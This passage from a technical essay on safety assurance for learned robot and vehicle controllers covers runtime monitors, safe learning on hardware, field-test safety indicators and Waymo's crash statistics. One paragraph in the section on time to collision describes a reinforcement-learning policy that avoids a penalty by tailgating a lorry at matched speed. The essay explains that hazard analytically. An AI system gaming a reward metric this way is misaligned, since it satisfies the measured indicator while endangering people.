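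Fourteen successful tests are also too few to show that failures are rare. If the tests had been independent random draws from the conditions of use, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Singletary is the chief executive of 3Laws, which sells robot safety software based on this research, so tests by an independent team would be valuable.

### A hazard analysis of the braking vehicle

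In a hazard analysis, engineers work out what happens if each part of a system fails. In a vehicle with a neural policy and a runtime monitor, the policy can fail alone without causing a collision, because the backup controller brakes in time. The engineers therefore have to look for a second fault that coincides with the first.

Suppose the policy doesn't brake at all. The monitor switches to a backup controller that brakes fully when h reaches 0. The vehicle travels at 15 m/s, and both the road and the monitor's model have μ = 0.7 unless the table gives other values.

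| Second fault | Effect | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | vehicle stops just in time | 0 |
| Switch acts 0.1 s late | braking starts 1.5 m too late | 4.5 m/s |
| Distance reading 3 m too long | braking starts 3 m too late | 6.4 m/s |
| Speed reading 10% too low | braking starts 3.1 m too late | 6.5 m/s |
| Brakes deliver half their force | stopping distance doubles | 10.6 m/s |
| Road has μ = 0.2 | stopping distance is 57.3 m | 12.7 m/s |
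| Sensor misses the obstacle | no intervention | 15 m/s |

Late switching is the easiest of these faults to fix. A monitor that runs ten times a second and checks only the present state can act up to 0.1 seconds late. Hobbs and colleagues' algorithms instead check the state that the command would lead to, and engineers can add a buffer for brake delays. They can also add buffers for bounded errors in distance and speed. For example, if the sensor can overstate distance by up to 3 m, the monitor subtracts 3 m from every reading.

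No reasonable safety buffer can compensate for an obstacle that the sensors miss completely. The policy and the monitor usually rely on the same sensors, so if the laser scanner fails to detect a glass door, neither accounts for it. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a provably safe system also needs a verified perception module.

The monitor can detect some sensor failures, such as a component that stops sending its regular "heartbeat" signal or a reading that is implausible. The right response is less clear. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because false navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This rule is reasonable when there is a pilot on board who is usually conscious. In a driverless vehicle, it would leave an unverified policy in sole control during a fault, so the vehicle would need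 a second backup that works without the failed sensor, such as a gentle stop.

If a safety filter assumes the wrong amount of grip, its model is wrong. Singletary and colleagues defend simplified models by pointing out that filters based on them have kept drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots safe in experiments. This is good evidence that a model can omit many details, but not that it can omit one that determines the stopping distance, as grip does.

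Faults that affect the policy and the monitor together also limit how far a monitor can reduce the accident rate. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure has a probability of one in a billion, according to Hobbs and colleagues. If a policy issues a potentially fatal command once in 1,000 hours, the monitor must miss no more than one in a million of those commands to bring fatal failures down to one in a billion hours.

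That calculation assumes that the controller and the monitor fail independently. On ice, a policy trained on dry roads brakes too late, and a monitor that assumes dry roads intervenes too late for the same reason. If ice makes both fail in one hour out of 10,000, the accident rate is at least one per 10,000 hours, however well the monitor works in other weather. Hobbs and colleagues describe runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence, not as a substitute for some confidence in the controller itself.

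### Needless interventions, conflicts and states without a way out

A monitor with large buffers for all these faults will intervene more often when there is no danger. Because of this problem, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" as their first requirement, "do not interfere" as their second, and "prevent collisions" as their third. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them with no protection.

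Researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention counts as needless. The designers used the results to set a threshold, under which a recovery is not needless if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late.

Needless interventions by a monitor can prevent a learned policy from doing its task. Fulton and Platzer's safe car, for instance, lost the vehicle ahead from most of its starting states. Designers can reduce the problem with a more capable backup controller, which makes more states recoverable and lets the monitor wait longer before intervening. A backup that can both steer and brake, for example, can act later than one that only brakes.

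An intervention can also create a hazard. Full braking in front of a closely following lorry may prevent one collision and cause another. To avoid such hazards, Auto GCAS has interlocks that block it during landing and aerial refuelling, among other situations. Each interlock removes protection while it is active, so designers have to show that blocking the intervention is safer than allowing it.

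Safety limits can conflict. If one monitor guards against hitting the ground and another against crossing a geofence, both may require a manoeuvre at the same time. One design, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, keeps the monitors separate and responds to the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. Engineers can then verify each part separately, but the aircraft may cross the geofence while avoiding the ground. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs considerably more and takes considerably longer to develop.

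Guardrails avoids the conflict for its own limits by using the smallest of the margins and a single backup manoeuvre, a level turn that leads away from the geofence without changing altitude. The turn might lead into the path of another aircraft. Singletary and colleagues leave that case to future work, which would use an evasive manoeuvre as the backup.

A machine can enter a state in which no command is safe even if none of its earlier commands was wrong. For example, if a vehicle that can only brake passes from dry asphalt onto ice at 15 m/s, 40 m from an obstacle, its state immediately changes from recoverable to unrecoverable. The argument for runtime assurance assumes that every state so far has been recoverable in reality, not only in the model, so the guarantee no longer holds once the vehicle is in an unrecoverable state.

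The backup controller can still reduce the harm by braking fully, which removes about 70 per cent of the vehicle's kinetic energy over the 40 m of ice. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that once a machine has left its safe set, steering it back is not always the best response. When a collision is inevitable, a controller can instead minimise the expected damage, for example by choosing what to hit and at what angle. A machine that may enter such states needs a second backup behaviour designed to limit harm.

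## Learning on the physical system itself

A runtime monitor can stop a vehicle from hitting an obstacle on ice, but it does not improve the policy, which needs experience of ice to drive better there. If no simulator contains a hazard, the policy has to experience it on the real machine, where every condition that occurs affects the training data, including conditions no engineer anticipated.

Learning on hardware can be quick. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a heavy four-legged robot trained directly on hardware reached a stable walking gait after three minutes. It completed all five trials without falling, while dragging a support frame that did not help it balance. This is encouraging, but with only five trials, the true fall rate could be as high as 45 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

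Learning on the machine is also the hardest case for safety assurance, because the policy keeps changing after it has been checked. In Real-DRL, a method by Mao and colleagues, the robot takes 30 sensor readings a second, and the published algorithm updates the policy after each one. Twenty 15-second episodes produce about 9,000 versions of the policy in five minutes. Testing one version in 459 episodes of the same length would take almost two hours.

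Learning also requires exploration, which means trying untested actions. Suppose the braking vehicle always brakes 40 m from an obstacle and could save time by braking later. It can only find out how much later by trying. If the grip is 0.6, the vehicle needs 19.1 m to stop from 15 m/s, so braking at 18 m ends in a collision at 3.6 m/s.

Safe exploration is the problem of learning on the physical system without violating the safety limits. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) states that poor performance is tolerable while a policy learns, but safety has to hold in every episode. That is impossible without some prior knowledge of the machine, because there would be no basis for considering any action safe. The methods differ mainly in the prior knowledge they assume. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies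 on simple geometric rules to keep the robot safe, while Real-DRL relies on a physical model.

### A learning agent and its teacher

Real-DRL builds on the Simplex architecture, but its backup controller also provides training data. A learning agent, the "DRL-Student", controls the robot most of the time. The backup, a physics-based controller called the "PHY-Teacher", takes over near the safety limits, and a trigger switches between the two.

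The trigger acts before the robot reaches the edge of the safe set. If the safety limits are −c < C·s < c, the teacher takes over at an inner boundary,

−ηc < C·s < ηc, with η between 0 and 1.

The space between the two boundaries allows for delays. In the indoor trials, for example, the robot's body had to stay within 12 cm of its target height. With η = 0.6, the teacher takes over at a deviation of 7.2 cm, which leaves a margin of 4.8 cm.

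When it takes over, the teacher aims for a nearby state s*, which is the current state scaled towards the target by a factor χ. With χ = 0.3, a deviation of 7.2 cm gives an intermediate goal of about 2.2 cm. The teacher then updates its equations with the latest sensor data and computes a matrix F for the control law

command = F·(s − s*).

It finds F by solving a set of matrix inequalities. According to the accompanying theorem, any solution keeps the robot in the safe set and the commands within their permitted range, and eventually brings the robot back inside the inner boundary, where the agent regains control.

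The update matters because a legged robot responds differently when it is tilted. In simulated terrain full of loose stones, the teacher kept the robot safe when its model was updated but not when the model was fixed. The updated version also withstood kicks. The model's equations treat the robot as a single rigid body, and the update changes only the orientation used in them. The equations have no term for friction with the ground, so the teacher has to treat ice as model mismatch.

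Solving the inequalities also takes time, which Mao and colleagues measured at 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 36 on an embedded Nvidia Jetson and 150 on a Raspberry Pi 4. At 30 readings a second, the Raspberry Pi would delay the teacher's first command by more than four control steps, and the buffer between the boundaries has to be wide enough to allow for this delay.

The agent learns from its own experience and from the teacher's. The program stores the two separately and draws each training batch from both, with the teacher's share given by

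ρ₁V(s) + ρ₂.

V(s) is 0 at the target and 1 at the edge of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safe set, and the designer chooses ρ₁ and ρ₂. With ρ₁ = 1, ρ₂ = 0 and V = 0.4, two samples in a batch of five come from the teacher. This is meant to give near-failures more weight, since they are rare in ordinary experience and random sampling would mostly miss them. In the simulated terrain experiment, though, ρ₁ was 0.01, ρ₂ was 0.05 and the batch size was 512, so the robot's state made little difference to the teacher's share, which ranged from 26 to 31 samples.

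On a simulated cart-pole, an agent trained with the sampling method stayed safer in rare situations than one trained without it. After 50 episodes, the teacher rarely had to take over.

### When the teacher's model is wrong

The theorem assumes that model mismatch is bounded. If h is the difference between the next state that the equations predict and the one that occurs, the assumption is

hᵀPh ≤ κ

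throughout a region around the intermediate goal. The matrix P weights the components of the error, and the designer sets κ.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in a snow squall or a natural disaster. Their program therefore estimates h from the latest readings and, if the bound fails, adds a command intended to cancel the error. They do not prove that the robot stays safe during this correction. The method assumes that the mismatch barely changes from one reading to the next. The robot's state has ten components but the command has only six, so the command cannot directly cancel some errors.

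On ice, a correction of this kind can command more braking than is physically possible. If a vehicle commands 6.9 m/s² of braking and decelerates at only 2.0 m/s², the program detects the difference within a fraction of a second and commands 4.9 m/s² more. The tyres are already at their limit, so the extra command has no effect. A correction can help when the machine has force in reserve, as a legged robot may have after someone puts a load on its back.

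As printed, the settings for both experiments also fail the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not apply to either. The theorem requires the robot to be within θc of the intermediate goal when the teacher takes over. For the indoor robot, the paper gives θ = 0.3, or 3.6 cm of height, but with η = 0.6 and χ = 0.3 the robot is 5 cm from the goal at that moment. Elsewhere the paper gives η = 0.3 for the same experiment. That value meets this condition but violates another, because κ would then have to be below about 0.0064 and the stated value is 0.01. The settings for the simulated terrain also fail the first condition. Mao and colleagues state that both sets satisfy the theorem, so there may be a misprint.

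### Trials indoors and on simulated ice

The indoor trials used a Unitree A1, a dog-sized, four-legged robot. The team trained an agent in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, then had the real robot walk at 0.35 m/s in 15-second episodes. They compared Real-DRL with Phy-DRL, an earlier method that trains in simulation with randomised friction and delays. Only Real-DRL kept the real robot within its limits.

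To find out what the agent had learned, the team switched off the teacher in episodes 1 and 20. By episode 20, after 300 seconds of learning, the agent kept the robot safe on its own. The robot counted as safe if its forward speed stayed within 0.6 m/s of the command and its height within 12 cm of the target. These limits are generous, because if the target height was the 24 cm used in simulation, the body could sink to half the target height without a violation.

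The team then introduced five disturbances that had never occurred in the agent's training:

- random noise added to the agent's commands
- a load of about 4 lb (1.8 kg) dropped on the robot's back
- a kick
- a denial-of-service fault, in which the robot's computing platform delays or blocks commands
- a sudden push from the side

The team tested random noise in three combinations: with the load, with the fault and a kick, and with the push. Real-DRL kept the robot safe in all three. These disturbances were new to the agent, but the team had chosen most of them, and the random noise was bounded by definition. The trials therefore show robustness to conditions the agent had not trained on, but a condition nobody has considered could be far more severe.

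The icy terrain existed only in simulation. Mao and colleagues used Nvidia's Isaac Gym to build a course with uneven ground, movable stones, trees, rocks and unexpected patches of ice for a Unitree Go2 robot. They tested each method after 4,500 training episodes.

| Method | Outcome | Waypoints reached | Travel time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL | fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | collided | 1 | – | – |
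| Runtime assurance | fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | collided | 2 | – | – |
| Teacher alone | finished | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | finished | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

The teacher completed the course without the agent, so the result is no evidence that learning was necessary for safety. Adding the agent made the robot 18 per cent faster and reduced its energy use by 19 per cent. Runtime assurance and neural Simplex also have backup controllers but failed, which is consistent with the team's explanation that a fixed model is inadequate on changing ground.

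Mao and colleagues describe the safety of their method as "assured", but the experiments alone cannot support that claim. The table gives one outcome per method, and one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. If the team ran each combination of disturbances once, three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. The claim therefore depends on the theorem, which relies on a bound on mismatch that the team did not measure on real ice.

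### Checking a policy against many possible machines

A reliable physics-based controller isn't always available. SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, instead uses a conservative policy trained on recorded data or in a simulator. At each step, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the conservative policy. If the sum is below the budget, the robot takes the action. For example, ignoring discounting, if the budget is 15 and the cost so far is 6, the robot would take the action if the estimate were 5, but the conservative policy would take over if it were 10.

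The new policy trains in a learned model of the machine, where an episode ends as soon as the conservative policy would have to take over. The new policy then receives only the reward that the conservative one could expect from that point on. This encourages the new policy to avoid takeovers whenever it can safely do better.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do without a takeover. Their method, SBSRL, checks a policy against many possible models of the machine, then runs it unchanged for a whole episode:

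1. Engineers supply a prior model and a bound on how wrong it can be.
2. The program draws M random models consistent with this knowledge.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays below the limit, with a margin, in every one of the M models. The policy must also visit states where the outcome is uncertain enough to be informative.
4. The machine runs this policy for one episode, and the program uses the new data to adjust any model that no longer fits.
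5. Learning ends when no policy that passes the safety check would provide enough new information.

Suppose three sampled models of the braking vehicle have grip values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The policy must start braking at least 22.9 m from the obstacle, which is the stopping distance in the worst model. If the first episode shows that the grip is between 0.58 and 0.65, the program raises the lowest value to 0.58, and the vehicle can brake at 19.8 m in the next episode. The margin in step 3 is necessary because the true grip may differ slightly from all the sampled values.

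The guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be close to the real machine. If a random model is close enough with probability p, the number needed is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

This is the formula for clean test runs with p in place of ε, because the probability of missing every time has the same form as the probability of passing every time. Vignola and colleagues show that p is at least exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)), where n is the number of state variables, B bounds the error of the prior model, and φ grows as the closeness requirement gets stricter. If B²/2 + φ were 1.5, a machine with four state variables would need 1,856 models at δ = 1%, and one with seven would need about 167,000.

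With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost on the real machine then stays within the limit in every episode. Unlike the scenario approach, the theorem does not require the real machine to be a random draw from the sampled distribution. But it limits only expected cost, and Vignola and colleagues point out that a single run may exceed the limit. The gambling policy, with its rare collisions, could therefore still meet the limit on expected cost.

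The safety theorem has three assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent and follow the same normal distribution at every step.
- The real dynamics are a fixed function, and their difference from the prior model is smooth, in a precise mathematical sense, and within a known bound.
- Engineers can find at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, in every model the bound allows.

A second theorem shows that learning ends after finitely many episodes with a nearly optimal policy, under additional conditions on how quickly the model can vary and how much there is to learn about it. The policy is nearly optimal only among those the program can reach from the initial safe policy through a continuous series of safe ones.

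Ice can violate the second assumption because grip changes abruptly at the edge of an icy patch, while the usual mathematical models allow only smooth changes. A road that freezes overnight also violates the assumption. The method can only narrow its range of plausible models. If it has learned on dry roads that a vehicle's grip is between 0.58 and 0.65, it would exclude the true value of 0.2 after the freeze, and more data from dry roads would make this error worse.

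### From theorem to race car

In simulation, Vignola and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum and a cart-pole, using 30 sampled models. The method stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on both tasks, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both. The main tests used a faster sampling method that the theorem does not cover. In a separate comparison, a version closer to the theory also stayed within the limit in all five training runs on each task.

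The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a target behind a pile of tyres. The kinetic energy lost in collisions was limited to 15, which allowed light contact. To give the method prior knowledge, the team first recorded 25,000 steps, or about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but suboptimal policy. The car then learned over 75 episodes, and the team repeated the experiment three times.

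Average reward rose above the initial policy's, and average cost stayed within the limit. A version that used only the average of the cost estimates had higher costs during learning. Both versions started from the same data, so this is good evidence that checking several models helps. It is weaker evidence about rare collisions, because the reported results are averages over three repetitions.

The theorem does not cover the race car. Because of delays, the policy needed a 45-dimensional record of recent states and commands, which was too large for the models in the theory, so Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks instead. They call this version an empirical heuristic that does not inherit the guarantee. Nothing ensures that at least one of the five networks is close to the real car, and they could all be wrong in the same way about a surface missing from the data.

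### Retraining offline instead

The alternative is the cycle that Tangri and Calliess describe, in which engineers periodically replace the policy with one retrained offline. Researchers already use this approach for robots that handle objects. *π*0.6* (2025) reports a test in which a robot had to fold a shirt from a starting position where its earlier policy often failed. The team collected 600 runs, retrained the policy offline with a method called RECAP, and repeated the cycle once. The final policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

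The amount of data varies widely. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), one round of RECAP used between 48 and 458 new runs per task, including human takeovers. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) used two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each, spread over eight tasks. Real-DRL's agent needed only five minutes, but it had the much narrower problem of adapting a walking policy to a new robot and speed. The shirt-folding result also measures success at a task where failure does little harm, so it shows that offline retraining can remove a known fault but not that it makes a vehicle safer.

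Offline retraining doesn't eliminate exploration. If every recorded run brakes at 40 m, the data contain no direct evidence about braking at 20 m, so a new policy that brakes at 20 m will be trying it for the first time in service. Wendl and colleagues describe the common remedy of penalising the policy in training for leaving the range of the data. This makes the new policy safer but limits how much it can improve in one cycle.

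This lets engineers examine the replacement policy before it controls anything. They can compute its reachable sets, run it through thousands of simulated scenarios and reject it if it fails, although they have to repeat these tests after each retraining. Every machine in a fleet also runs the same weights, so a hundred robots can contribute evidence about one policy. If each robot learned on its own, their policies would soon differ, and each policy would have only a hundredth of the operating experience.

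Learning on board is faster than offline retraining but still too slow for a first encounter. The braking vehicle on ice hits the obstacle within four seconds, whereas the Real-DRL agent learned for up to 300 seconds before it could operate without its teacher. With either method, safety during the first encounter depends on the monitor or backup controller.

Onboard learning is therefore most useful for conditions that last longer than a few minutes but end before engineers can release a new policy, such as a heavy load, a damaged joint or a day of ice. Even then, a machine that works near people can often slow down or stop until a tested policy is ready. On present evidence that is the safer choice, because neither method has a guarantee shown to cover its hardware trials. Onboard learning is easier to justify for a small robot in an enclosed area, where a fall would do little harm.

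## Safety indicators measured in field tests

A safety indicator is a quantity that engineers record in a test as evidence of how safe the system is. The obvious one is the number of collisions, but a good policy rarely collides, so a short trial reveals little about its collision rate. Engineers therefore also record events that tend to come before harm, such as close passes, takeovers by a supervisor and motors working near their limits. These happen often enough to count in a week of testing, but they are easier to misread because each can become less frequent for reasons unrelated to safety.

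| Family | Formula | Unit | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | events ÷ exposure | collisions, falls or injuries per hour or million miles | incident reports, distance logs |
| Violations | number of times h drops below 0; total time with h < 0; largest value of −h | count; seconds; metres or g | onboard sensors, external tracking |
| Margin | smallest distance; gap ÷ closing speed; smallest h or largest V | metres; seconds; depends on h or V | range sensors, external tracking |
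| Interventions | takeovers ÷ exposure; backup time ÷ total time | per hour; per cent | control log |
| Strain | change in acceleration ÷ time (jerk); torque ÷ rated torque; temperature | m/s³; per cent; °C | accelerometers, motor controllers |
| Warning signs | measured minus predicted next state; distance of an input from the training data | unit of the state; multiples of the usual spread | onboard log, training data |
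| Recovery | time until the machine is back in its normal range and stays there; recoveries ÷ disturbances | seconds; per cent | onboard log, measured size of the disturbance |

Here h is a margin that is positive inside the safe set and negative outside it, as in the barrier filter, and V is a Lyapunov function. All seven families describe what the machine did, whereas the verified safety rate in the VIA study comes from a calculation about the policy's possible commands.

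### Harm per hour or per mile

A rate of harm divides the number of events by the exposure, meaning the hours or miles in which they could have happened. A four-legged robot that falls 4 times in 20 hours of walking has a rate of 0.2 falls per hour. For n events, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from the rate divided by k to the rate multiplied by k, where

k = exp(1.96 / √n).

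With four falls, k is 2.7, so the true rate could be from about 0.08 to 0.53 falls per hour. The formula assumes that falls are independent and conditions stay the same. With no events, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the exposure, as in the calculation of how many miles a fleet must drive.

Counting harm measures what people ultimately care about, but it gives no early warning and leaves out near misses. The rate of harm can also drop without any change in the policy. A walking robot will probably fall less if it spends its next 20 hours on flat concrete. If it walks at half the speed but falls as often per kilometre, its falls per hour halve. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examines one car maker's crash reports and warns that crash rates cannot be meaningfully compared without consistent definitions of a crash and of exposure.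 A complete count of harm also includes injuries to the people who run the test.

### Violations and shrinking margins

Describing violations, or departures from the safe set, takes three numbers: their count, duration and depth. In the indoor trials of Real-DRL, the robot's body had to stay within 12 cm of its target height. A deviation that peaks at 14 cm and exceeds the limit for half a second is one violation, 0.5 seconds long and 2 cm deep. The count alone is a poor guide to severity, because one robot may cross the limit ten times by a millimetre while another sinks by 20 cm once and falls. In the Guardrails flights, the violations were only fractions of a g deep, which was a better reason to call them harmless than their number would have been.

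Violations can warn of harm if the limits are set well short of the point where damage occurs. They don't reveal hazards that the limits don't cover, such as the rapid loss of speed in some of the Guardrails tests. The number of recorded violations also falls if engineers widen a limit, smooth the sensor data or log too slowly. A log that takes 30 readings a second, one every 33 milliseconds, can miss a hard impact on a leg if the impact lasts only 10 milliseconds. Sensor failures also hide violations. A robot that doesn't detect a glass door records no violation when it drives into it, so a trial needs at least one measurement that doesn't depend on the robot's own sensors, for example from cameras in the room.

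Safety margins can shrink before any violation occurs. Suppose V is 1 at the edge of the safe region, and the largest value of V in each run climbs from 0.4 to 0.7 over a month. The robot has stayed within every limit, but a joint may be wearing out or the floor may have changed.

Minimum distance is the easiest margin to explain, but it does not account for speed. Half a metre is ample when a robot passes a person at 0.2 m/s but alarming at 2 m/s. Minimum distance also improves if the robot stands still for half the day or works in empty corridors.

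### Time to collision on a slippery road

Time to collision adds speed to distance. It is the time until two road users would touch if neither changed speed or direction:

time to collision = gap / closing speed.

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 20 m gap closing at 5 m/s gives 4 seconds. The formula gives no finite value when the gap isn't closing, so Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) use the inverse, max(0, closing speed) / gap, in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The inverse is 0.25 per second in this example, and zero when the gap is constant or growing.

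Neither version contains the friction coefficient μ. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, and both brake at the same moment, as hard as the road allows.

| | Dry asphalt, μ = 0.7 | Ice, μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision before braking | 4 s | 4 s |
| Stopping distance of the car ahead | 7.3 m | 25.5 m |
| Stopping distance of the vehicle | 16.4 m | 57.3 m |
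| Result | stops 10.9 m behind the car | hits the car after 4 s |

On ice both slow down at the same low rate, so the gap keeps closing at 5 m/s until they collide. A fixed warning threshold has the same weakness. A vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v can stop only if the time to collision is more than v/(2μg). At 15 m/s this minimum is 1.1 seconds on dry asphalt and 3.8 seconds on ice, so a threshold of 2 seconds leaves time to stop on the dry road but not on the icy one.

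A barrier value can be a better indicator because it includes the stopping distance. For two moving vehicles, it is the gap plus the stopping distance of the car ahead minus that of the vehicle behind, which gives 10.9 m on dry asphalt and −11.8 m on ice. But if the software that analyses the log assumes a grip value of μ = 0.7, it will report 10.9 m on ice as well. Field test reports should therefore state where the grip value came from.

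Reinforcement learning adds a further problem when an indicator is part of the reward. If training penalises only a short time to collision, the policy can avoid the penalty by driving 3 m behind a lorry at exactly the lorry's speed, because the gap isn't closing and the inverse time to collision is therefore zero. If both are travelling at 15 m/s on dry asphalt when the lorry brakes fully, and the vehicle responds half a second later, they collide about 1.1 seconds after the lorry began to brake.

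### Takeovers that halve while distances shrink

An intervention occurs when a monitor, backup controller or human supervisor overrides the policy. The control log records interventions automatically, and they can expose weaknesses in the policy before anyone is hurt. But the number of interventions depends on the supervisor as much as on the policy.

A hypothetical delivery robot runs for 100 hours a week under a remote supervisor. In the first week, the supervisor takes over whenever the robot comes within 1 m of a person. In the second week, the company lowers the threshold to 0.7 m. The policy and the traffic stay the same, and the robot always rolls another 0.2 m after a takeover.

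| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover threshold | 1.0 m | 0.7 m |
| Takeovers | 40 | 20 |
| Takeovers per hour | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Approaches to within 1 m | 40 | 40 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.8 m | 0.5 m |

The robot approaches people as often as before, and its closest approach is now 30 cm closer, yet it would look twice as good on a chart of takeovers alone. Counting approaches to within a fixed distance avoids this error, because that count does not depend on when the supervisor acts. Engineers can also replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what the policy would have done without it. A rise in takeovers is just as easy to misread, because a new supervisor who pays closer attention will take over more often and make the test safer.

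The number of interventions can fall while the share of time that a backup controller is active rises. A latched switch that keeps the backup in command for 5 seconds at a time may produce 10 interventions and 50 seconds of backup time. Without the latch, rapid switching between controllers might produce 40 interventions of half a second each, or 20 seconds of backup time. A filter such as Guardrails, which blends two commands, has no clear moment of takeover, so a report could instead give the average weight of the backup command. None of these figures reflects a danger that both the policy and the monitor miss.

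### Strain, warning signs and recovery

Rising motor torque or temperature on an unchanged task can reveal a worn bearing or a heavier load days before a fall. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, can reveal chatter between a policy and its filter. These measurements show how hard the machine is working, not how much danger it is in. If a vehicle's brakes build up to full force in 0.2 seconds, the average jerk over that time is 34 m/s³ on dry asphalt. On ice it is only 10 m/s³ because the tyres have less grip, even though the vehicle is far less likely to stop in time.

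**Prediction error** is a more direct sign of ice, because a vehicle that brakes hard there slows down much less than its model predicts. But the error appears only when the vehicle brakes hard enough to exceed the available grip. At a commanded 1.5 m/s², the icy road provides enough grip and the prediction is correct, so a policy that brakes gently could drive on ice for a long time without triggering a warning.

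**Unfamiliar inputs** are sensor readings unlike those in the training data. One common measure is

D² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m),

where x is the current input, m is the average training input and Σ describes how the training inputs vary. For a single reading, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. A high value can warn the operator before the policy makes a mistake, but a repainted wall may score higher than a glass door that looks like an open corridor. Retraining can also hide the problem. Once engineers add icy roads to the training data, ice no longer counts as unfamiliar, even if the policy still crashes on it.

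Most alarms for rare hazards are false. Suppose that one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector flags 95 per cent of dangerous situations and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In 1,000 situations it raises about 11 alarms, of which only about one is genuine. Raising the alarm threshold reduces the number of alarms logged, but the detector may then miss the dangerous situation.

Recovery tests measure how a machine responds to a known disturbance, such as a push of a certain force and duration. Slower recovery can reveal a weak joint even if the robot stays upright. An average recovery time is misleading if it leaves out the failures. If one controller recovers from all ten pushes in 2 seconds on average, and another recovers from the six weakest in 1 second but falls after the other four, the second has the better average. Reports therefore have to give the number of recoveries and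 the size of the pushes along with the average time.

### Waymo's crash rate and the human one

The largest body of public evidence on driverless vehicles concerns harm. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The robotaxis drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. Their crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

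The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), required companies to report almost any contact, whereas human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. At least two of the three had to agree. The choice of definition makes an enormous difference, as their counts for Waymo's driverless vehicles show:

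| What counts as a crash | Crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash on a public road reported to the regulator | 372 | 7.4 |
| Certainly or possibly serious enough for a police report | 64 | 1.28 |
| Certainly serious enough for a police report | 25 | 0.5 |
| Human drivers: crashes reported to the police | 900,509 | 4.06 |

The same vehicles look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers or eight times safer, depending on which row's definition is used. Teoh and colleagues chose the middle definition, which is reasonable and probably somewhat unfavourable to Waymo. As a check, they looked at how often the crash reports mentioned police involvement. Across all the driverless companies, police involvement was mentioned for 68 per cent of the crashes the team had judged certainly reportable, 42 per cent of those judged possibly reportable and 16 per cent of the rest.

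The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.25 to 0.40, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The mix of cities is not a plausible explanation either, because weighting the human rates by the miles Waymo drove in each city reduces the human figure only to about 3.8, and Waymo's rate is still 67 per cent lower. Differences within each city are harder to rule out, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human ones, and nobody publishes the miles driven on each kind of road. The study left out motorways because Waymo did not use them without a driver at the time.

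Smaller groups of crashes support much weaker conclusions:

- In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 35 per cent lower, but the interval formula above gives a range from 4 to 56 per cent.
- In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, on the basis of two crashes.
- For crashes with cyclists, the ratio was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Three crashes are compatible with a large benefit or a large increase in risk.
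- Waymo had no fatal crashes. At the human rate, about 1.1 of its vehicles would have been in one over 50 million miles, and the chance of none would still have been 33 per cent.

Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent for Waymo vehicles, partly because a driverless car can travel empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes nobody was in the Waymo vehicle, so there were fewer people to injure. Travelling empty protects people who might otherwise have been in the car, but that part of the reduction isn't evidence that the car drives better.

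The study also can't show how well the vehicles perform on slippery roads. Only 2 of the 64 crashes happened on a wet surface, a share similar to that for human drivers, but calculating a crash rate for wet roads would require knowing how many miles the vehicles drove on them. The total mileage is available only because Waymo publishes it voluntarily. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody can calculate how often their vehicles crash.

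There is strong evidence that Waymo's service had a lower crash rate than ordinary drivers in those places and years, and earlier studies using other methods support the same conclusion. But Teoh and colleagues note that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a service "safe", because the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

### A model of an attentive driver

A stricter comparison is with a driver who is sober and watching the road. No crash database separates such drivers from the rest, so researchers simulate one. Schumann and colleagues, four of whom work at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology, built a model that responds to a conflict in stages:

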